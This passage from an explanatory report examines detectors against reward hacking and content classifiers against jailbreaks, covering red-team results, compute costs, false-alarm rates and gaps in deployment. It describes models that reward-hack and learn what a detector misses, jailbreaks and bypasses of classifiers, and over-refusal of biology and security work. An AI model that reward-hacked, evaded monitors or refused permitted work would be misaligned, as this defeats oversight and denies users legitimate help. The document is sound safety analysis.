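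The improved designs flagged more answers and included easier problems, so that honest attempts earned more reward. In the coding task, all runs without a detector ended in hacking when the model could solve 20% of the problems at the start, but only 60% did when it could solve 49%. The researchers also used a more capable judge and used the probe as a screen instead of a penalty. The table shows how much each design reduced hacking compared with training without a detector.

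| Task and detector | Basic penalty | Improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | No reduction | 22.4 points |
| Medical chat, judge | Some reduction | 23.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction | 9 points |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction | 86.2 points |

The abstract for the ICML 2026 conference overstates the full results by reporting that the improved designs reduced hacking from 70–100% to 0%. The judge eliminated hacking in the biographies, and in medical chat both detectors reduced it to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe did little to reduce hacking in the biographies. It caught 68% of made-up facts in its test data but only about 30% of the hacks that appeared during training. Removing screening from that design would have helped slightly. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully prevented hacking without reducing performance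 somewhat, and all their results come from one small model.

The improved medical probe wrongly flagged 48% of harmless answers in a test on similar questions. It could still work as a screen, because discarding harmless answers only reduces the amount of training data. A gate with the same false positive rate would refuse almost half of all legitimate requests.

### Why a screen is not a gate

Screening resembles a constraint in that a flagged hack earns nothing, however high its reward would have been. But it restricts only which answers the model learns from. The model can keep producing hacks throughout training and afterward, and nothing blocks them.

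A gate used during training, by contrast, can push the model away from the hacks it catches, as a penalty of 3.5 would. If the model gets no reward for a blocked hack, the hack earns less than an honest wrong answer, which still earns 0.5. Like the penalty, the gate can also teach the model its errors. Pushing the model away from hacks can help, since Beigi and colleagues found that penalizing signs of hacking worked better than just not rewarding them.

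These results complicate the argument that a constraint is safer because it gives a system less incentive to exploit the classifier. Screening with a probe removed almost all of that incentive, and the probe stayed as accurate as before. Hacking could still spread because the task still rewarded hacks the probe missed and behavior close to hacking. The penalty discouraged hacking, but the same signal also taught the model what the detector missed.

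Developers could avoid this trade-off by training without the detector and adding it as a gate at run time. But on the coding task, they would start with a model that hacks 79% of the time. A gate that caught 90% of hacks would block 71% of all answers, and more than a quarter of the answers it let through would still be hacks. In the Atari games, the gate could replace a forbidden move with a safe one and the agent could play on, but a gate on the coding task can't replace a hack with a working program that the model never learned to write.

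## Red-team tests of content classifiers

A classifier that blocks outputs reduces a system's usefulness less when the system can easily write something acceptable instead, as with stories, where a scene can continue in many ways. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, put a classifier between a story generator and its readers, then paid people to red-team it by deliberately trying to get prohibited text past it.

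### Filtering injuries out of stories

The generator received three sentences of a story and wrote one more, which was not supposed to describe anyone being injured. The researchers trained a classifier on 166,210 human-labelled examples and used it to score each new sentence. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another.

Ziegler and colleagues looked for the strictest threshold that readers would hardly notice. They had people compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, where a 50% preference for the filtered ones meant no loss of quality. They chose the lowest threshold that kept this preference above 48% with 95% confidence. It was about 0.2%, so the system rejected any sentence that the classifier gave more than a 1-in-500 chance of containing an injury. The filter wrongly rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, yet people preferred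 its output 49% of the time. In a test on 100,033 ordinary samples, it missed two of 2,447 injuries.

A false alarm does little harm here because the generator can try again. But many questions to a chatbot have only one good answer, and a classifier that blocked a quarter of those answers would make the chatbot nearly useless. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the reliability they achieved to the strict threshold, and leave open whether other tasks would allow one.

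The researchers also tried adversarial training, which means finding inputs that a model gets wrong and training it on them. Over three rounds, they replaced 18,910 of the ordinary examples with examples from attacks. The average time contractors needed to find a new violation that the filter missed roughly doubled, from 13 to 26 minutes with a software tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The contractors only had to bring the score below 5%. Getting it below 0.2%, the filter's strict setting, is much harder and would probably have taken longer.

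Ordinary samples didn't reveal this improvement, so deliberate attacks can distinguish classifiers that random testing can't. Every version of the classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries, and missing two is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%.

The remaining failures tended to be milder. In a sample of ten failures of the final classifier, the worst only implied that a character's father had already died. But when the researchers attacked the classifier themselves, they found failures that described direct injuries. This was partly because they searched differently from the contractors, so the time it takes to break a classifier also depends on who attacks it.

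### Gates trained from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built gates for a more serious purpose. They wanted to stop Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from helping people to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They concentrated on universal jailbreaks, meaning single ways of prompting that defeat a system's safeguards across most harmful requests. Someone without training would need correct, detailed answers at every step of a long process. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers in a ten-step process is

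0.6^10 ≈ 0.6%

Real steps aren't independent, because a jailbreak that works on one question often works on similar ones. A universal jailbreak would bring the chance close to 100%.

Classifier training starts with a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The version for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category, and developers then use software to translate, reword and otherwise vary them. To cover a new danger, developers can edit the rules and generate new examples, so they don't have to wait for real violations as Saunders and colleagues did in Atari games. Sharma and colleagues consider the permitted categories essential for keeping false alarms down.

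The system has two classifiers. One checks the user's prompt. The other checks the answer as the chatbot writes it and, after every token (a word or part of a word), estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate rises above the threshold, the system stops the answer.

Once an answer has stopped, it can't resume, so the highest estimate so far decides the outcome. Training takes this into account by using a mixture:

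(1 − ω) × current estimate + ω × highest estimate so far

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises to 1 during training. Starting with the highest estimate could make training unstable, because the classifier would learn from only one token in each answer.

### Paid attacks and a public challenge

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over two months, 183 of them actively participated. They tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions, and an answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so they describe it as over 3,000 hours.

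None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. When answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's, the best report answered five questions, and the best participant answered six across all their reports. One report seemed to succeed only because a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the answer.

The most successful participants mostly exploited the automated grader instead of the classifiers. They earned points for answers that the researchers judged much less useful than an unguarded model's. The test was itself subject to Goodhart's law, since participants were paid according to a proxy for dangerous information.

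The prototype was also too strict for everyday use, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version for chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, its refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than Claude's without classifiers, and it needed 23.7% more computation. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. The paper's abstract reports this version's increases in refusals and computation soon after the 3,000 hours of red teaming, but the red team attacked only the prototype.

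In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a system that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's account (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge and had more than 300,000 conversations. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

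Testers found a universal jailbreak for the public system but not for the prototype, but this does not show that the public system was weaker. If testers needed an average of 3,700 hours to find a universal jailbreak for the prototype, they would still have a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. The two tests also had different questions, participants and prizes.

### A probe in front of a stronger classifier

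*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes Anthropic's next system, which replaces the separate input and output classifiers with classifiers that read both sides of a conversation. An answer such as "about twenty minutes, then let it cool" could be part of a bread recipe or of instructions for making something dangerous, and a classifier can tell which only if it also reads the question.

Running a large classifier on every conversation takes a lot of compute, so the system first uses a probe. The probe takes the activations that Claude already computes as it writes each token, multiplies them by learned weights and adds them up. In the paper's example, which uses an open model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about eight billion.

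Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge an answer before it is complete. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimated probability of harm for the shared paragraph toward 50%. Anthropic's researchers instead give the most weight to the points where the probe is most confident of harm, so the opening hardly counts. They also average the scores over 16 tokens during training, which makes a single odd word less likely to stop an answer.

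When the probe passes a suspicious exchange to the second, larger classifier, the system combines their scores, both measured as log-odds:

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe estimates an 88% chance of harm and the second classifier estimates 5%, the combined estimate is about 44%. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On past jailbreak attempts, the second classifier's scores agreed less with the probe's than with those of another language-model classifier.

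The researchers compared four systems by counting high-risk vulnerabilities. They define these as attacks that get answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Computing cost compared with the first system | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
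| One classifier that reads both sides | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, with prizes of up to $35,000. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. In a month of tests on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and fewer than 1% of those ended in a refusal. The paper puts the added computation at roughly 1%.

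The savings are clearer than the gain in security. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 queries. If all four systems were equally secure, a split this favorable to the newer ones would occur less than 5% of the time. These results are fair evidence that reading both sides helps, but very weak evidence that the final system is harder to break than the two before it.

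Tests of the third system show how much the result depends on the attackers. No jailbreak from the bounty program made the system answer every question in detail, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks after substantial effort with automated tools.

Some jailbreaks also make the model's answers worse. Two jailbreaks that worked on the first system reduced the tested Claude model's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. A classifier can therefore reduce the danger even when attackers bypass it, if the only ways to do so make the answers worse. The difference between 32% and 49% suggests that attackers may find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

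### How much effort experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the safeguards of leading AI companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that the institute's experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested, but that the effort required had risen sharply. An expert needed ten minutes to elicit answers about biological misuse from one system, and more than seven hours to do so from another released six months later.

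Part of that difference is because the expert in the ten-minute case used a publicly known vulnerability, while the later system required a new one. Once a specialist has spent seven hours finding a jailbreak, someone else may be able to copy it in minutes unless the developer has fixed the problem.

Companies have put less work into protecting areas other than biology, and the institute found systems much easier to break there. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of the institute's red team, Davies (2025) reports that breaking a system took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models weren't much more resistant to attack either. Across the models in one public competition, scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

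More recent figures for well-defended systems are in the same range. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's team had obtained hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, which probably describes the same test, reported that the experts' jailbreak worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied.

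*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, measures how much money it takes to break a model's safeguards. In July 2026, it tested whether four models could be made to help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break, while the tests did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for different numbers of attempts, and the model passes at n attempts only if it resists all n. Even if the chance of failure per attempt is small, the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of attempts, so a single success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker can make. OpenAI ran these tests without its production classifiers, so they measure the model's own refusals and not the protection the classifiers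 add.

### What an unsuccessful attack proves

Red-team tests measure how much effort it takes to make a system fail, but they can't show that it won't fail. If people could find a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's final system once every 580 hours on average, there would still be a 5% chance that nobody would find one in 1,736 hours. Finding none in that time therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only average rates higher than one every 580 hours. Even this assumes that future attackers will be about as skilled as the participants and use similar methods.

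In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated, adaptive attack that had produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, including deployed classifiers. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball et al., 2025) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some language models have harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones.

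Effort is still worth measuring, because a safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to defeat will stop many people who would have defeated a weaker one in ten minutes. It also gives the developer more time to notice the attack. Effort measurements are most useful for comparing systems that the same people attacked under the same rules, as FAR.AI's leaderboard does.

### Outside attackers and trained policies

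Withstanding a red team is only weak evidence that a classifier would hold up as part of a training objective, because a red-teamer gets much less information than a training algorithm does. The red-teamer usually sees an answer or a block, but not the classifier's score, so if every attempt is blocked, they can't tell which ones came close. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, notes that closed models had been hard to jailbreak because attackers couldn't access their internal parameters.

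Anthropic's public challenge was in some respects easier for attackers than real use. Anthropic points out that its automated grader told participants almost immediately whether an answer was right, whereas a real criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. In real use, the company can also investigate people who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and retrain the classifiers in response, but it left them unchanged during the challenge.

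A policy in training gets a numerical reward for every attempt, and each update makes the successful attempts more likely. Unlike a human attacker, it doesn't risk having its account suspended. The Road Runner agent had played 16 million frames before it found a lasting way past the Blocker, about 80 times the number of queries in the attack on Anthropic's final system. However, a single move in a game is a much smaller attempt than a prompt. People also need fewer attempts because they can reason about what the developers overlooked and learn from one another.

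A policy can also learn more about a classifier's errors from each attempt when the classifier is part of the objective than when the same classifier is used as a gate. If a gate operates during training and blocked answers earn nothing, the reward shows only which answers passed. If the classifier's score is the penalty, the reward also separates answers that nearly passed from those that didn't come close, so the policy can improve steadily even while the classifier flags every answer.

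The difference is especially large for probes. Anthropic argues that an attacker can manipulate Claude's output more easily than its internal representations. That is plausible if the attacker can influence those representations only through prompts, but training changes the weights that produce them. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, using a probe as a training penalty weakened the probe even in a run where the model never hacked.

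Anthropic's researchers suggest that future systems could use the classifier's signals to guide Claude's choice of words as well as to stop answers. This might prevent more harmful answers, but it would also make Claude's sampling favor text that the classifier scores as harmless, including harmful text that it misclassifies. The 1,736 hours of outside attacks didn't test the probe on text selected this way.

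## Content classifiers in daily service

Most people who use a chatbot want help with ordinary work, unlike the red teams that try to break a classifier. Once a classifier is in service, its developers learn how often it interferes with that work. They also have to fix it when someone finds a way past it, and make sure it is switched on wherever people use the model.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with new classifiers that screen requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train another model. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

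Rerouting a request after a false alarm disrupts the user less than refusing it would. The user can carry on, though perhaps with a worse answer, much as the Atari gate replaced a forbidden move with a safe one. A dangerous request gets at most the help the older model would have given, and that model has its own safeguards. Anthropic could therefore accept more false alarms, and it acknowledged at launch that the classifiers were stricter than ideal.

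### Who the classifiers affect

In Anthropic's early data, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% of queries that Constitutional Classifiers++ refused, because the new classifiers cover more subjects and a session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests, each with an independent 0.25% chance of being flagged, about 4.9% of sessions would include at least one flag.

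The average is also a poor guide to any particular user's experience. If 4% of sessions were about biology and the classifiers interrupted all of them and no others, the overall figure would still be below 5%. Outside tests suggest that the interruptions were concentrated in certain subjects. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam.

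Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company chose to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, a retrained classifier reduced biology-related rerouting by about 85%. Anthropic had rewritten the rules behind the classifier's training data to describe harmless uses in more detail.

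Unlike raising the threshold, retraining can reduce false alarms without letting more violations through. Anthropic checked that the new version "would still generally trigger" on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could serve either medicine or weapons. But the announcement doesn't give a rate of missed violations, so outsiders can't tell whether the new version misses more than the old one did.

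False positive rates also depend on what the developer means to block. Anthropic counts a false positive when the classifier flags something outside its intended scope, which includes dual-use work such as virology. If the classifier blocks a vaccine researcher's question about a virus, it has worked as intended, even though the researcher meant no harm.

### Security work and the cost of repairs

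Cybersecurity has the same problem, because defenders and attackers use many of the same techniques. Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, mostly help attackers.
- High-risk dual uses include penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a system with its owner's permission.
- Low-risk dual uses include finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find.
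- Benign uses include debugging and fixing known flaws.

The classifiers are meant to block the first two groups. They also block a large fraction of the third and some of the fourth, as a "safety margin" that makes dangerous requests less likely to get through. With a wide margin, an attacker who barely evades the classifier can get through only requests that are probably harmless.

Amazon researchers soon tested this margin. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended access to the model until July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including several much less capable ones. In Anthropic's view, the bypass had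 reached only the safety margin. The Amazon technique was not a universal jailbreak, and a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours had found none before the launch.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies to one known technique and may not hold for variations on it. The extra false alarms affect everyone who writes code with the model, and a red-team test that ends when someone finds a weakness doesn't measure them.

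Individual complaints show what kinds of mistakes occur but not how often. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes a scientist whose greeting triggered the safeguards and a bug report about a security architect's résumé. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including its memory, files and search results, so text the user didn't type can trigger them even when the user's message is harmless.

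### A safeguard that users couldn't see

Another safeguard, which at first worked in secret, covered the development of advanced AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 would weaken its answers when it detected such work, for example on the infrastructure used to train large models. The only notice critics could point to was a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, also objected to the restriction itself. In a post that Fortune (2026) quoted, he argued that the lab with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI work and let everyone else have access.

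The day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible and send flagged requests to Opus 4.8. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it and it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. Anthropic called its choice to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized.

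Secrecy makes it harder for attackers to learn the classifier's errors, but the developer also loses corrections from honest users. A researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model withheld help, and so can't report a false alarm.

### When harmful conversations are rare

A classifier can also flag conversations for people to review instead of blocking them. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation immediately after responding. Following a short added instruction, Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request and, if so, what kind of harm. It also gives a priority score for human review, notes whether it refused, and explains its assessment in a sentence. This takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation.

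On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't count harmful conversations that both missed. The two might well miss some of the same ones, for example when a user has a convincing cover story.

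As in the earlier example with Llama Guard, most flags will be false alarms if harm is rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 in 10,000 conversations is seriously harmful. A million conversations then contain 100 harmful ones, of which the method flags 94. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, or 9,999 harmless conversations. The share of flags that are correct is

94 / (94 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

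If 1 in 100 conversations were harmful, about 49% of the conversations flagged by the same method would be harmful. To raise that share to 50% at the original prevalence, the method would need a false positive rate of about 0.009%, less than a hundredth of its actual rate.

Whether a precision of 0.9% is good enough depends on what a flag triggers. If a flag only sends the request to an older model, about 1% of harmless conversations get a possibly worse answer, and nobody has to read them. If a flag automatically closed the user's account, more than 99% of the closures would be mistakes. Human review avoids those mistakes, but at five minutes per conversation, reviewers would spend about 840 hours finding 94 harmful conversations, or about nine hours for each.

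A second automated check can reduce that work. If it kept 90% of the harmful conversations and 1% of the false alarms, reviewers would see about 85 harmful conversations and 100 harmless ones, which would take about 15 hours. In practice, the second check may discard far more than 10% of the harmful conversations. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discusses Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI use, where a second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also removed most of the correct flags.

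### Conversations that no classifier checked

A content classifier protects only the traffic it screens. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed that the company's biological-weapons classifiers had not been running from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with Claude and judge its answers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

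The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors couldn't reliably screen out people who might try to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that such a person could probably have gotten a job with one of them.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the gap. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red teaming. This is some evidence that little harm resulted, although the search could also have missed violations.

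A more accurate classifier would not have helped with these exchanges. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of the violations it checks but checks only 95% of traffic. If violations are spread evenly, it catches 94% of them. If attackers know which traffic it doesn't check, it may catch none of theirs. Red-team tests of the classifier wouldn't reveal this gap, because the test attacks go through the classifier.

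The gap also shows an advantage of using a classifier in training. Training changes the model itself, so whatever the model has learned about avoiding harm still applies when someone forgets to switch on a gate. In the Atari experiments, by contrast, the gate kept working when the agent forgot what it had learned.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the main worry is the likelihood of similar mistakes elsewhere. If someone claimed to have gotten around the classifiers, he would suspect that they had found a route without classifiers rather than a jailbreak. The risk report describes another such route. A few contractors obtained an access key for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, and could use the model without restrictions. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low.

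### Charging for blocked requests

By September 2026, Anthropic was charging for some requests that its classifiers blocked before the model had written anything. It charges for blocked requests related to biology, distillation and the development of advanced AI models, but not cybersecurity. Anthropic says it does this to "disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards" and that the charged categories are those with the lowest false positive rates.

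Because of the charge, attackers pay for each wording they try, even if it is blocked. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request of 2,000 tokens would cost 2 cents. At that rate, the 198,000 queries in the attack on Anthropic's final system would cost about $4,000 if the classifiers blocked them all. That might deter a casual attacker, but it is small compared with the prizes of up to $35,000 in that test.

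The policy is good evidence that Anthropic regards mass retries as a source of pressure on its classifiers, but it doesn't show how much the charge reduces those retries. Some harmless users also pay the charge, because beneficial life-science work and harmless machine-learning work can trigger these categories, as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* acknowledges.

### Violations that nobody sees

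Users complain about false alarms, but someone who gets dangerous help from a chatbot has every reason not to report it. Field data therefore reveal much more about false alarms than about missed violations. In a threat report covering December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) describes misuse that it detected, nearly all of it involving models less capable than Fable 5. Fable 5's classifiers may have deterred attackers, but the model had also been available for less than three months of that period, and some misuse of it may have escaped detection.

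Checking random conversations is a slow way to find missed violations. In the example with 100 harmful conversations in a million, the method misses six, which are among about 990,000 unflagged conversations. Reviewers would have to read about 165,000 of those, on average, to find each one.

A second detection method can find misuse that the first one misses. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse since June that other methods hadn't identified, and that it has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. The overlap between two methods can also be used to roughly estimate how many cases both miss. If one finds 80 harmful conversations, the other finds 60, and 48 appear on both lists, the second method has found 60% of the first one's cases. If the methods make independent errors, the second has found about 60% of all cases, so there are about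 100 in total, including about eight that neither method found. If the methods tend to miss the same conversations, both numbers are higher.
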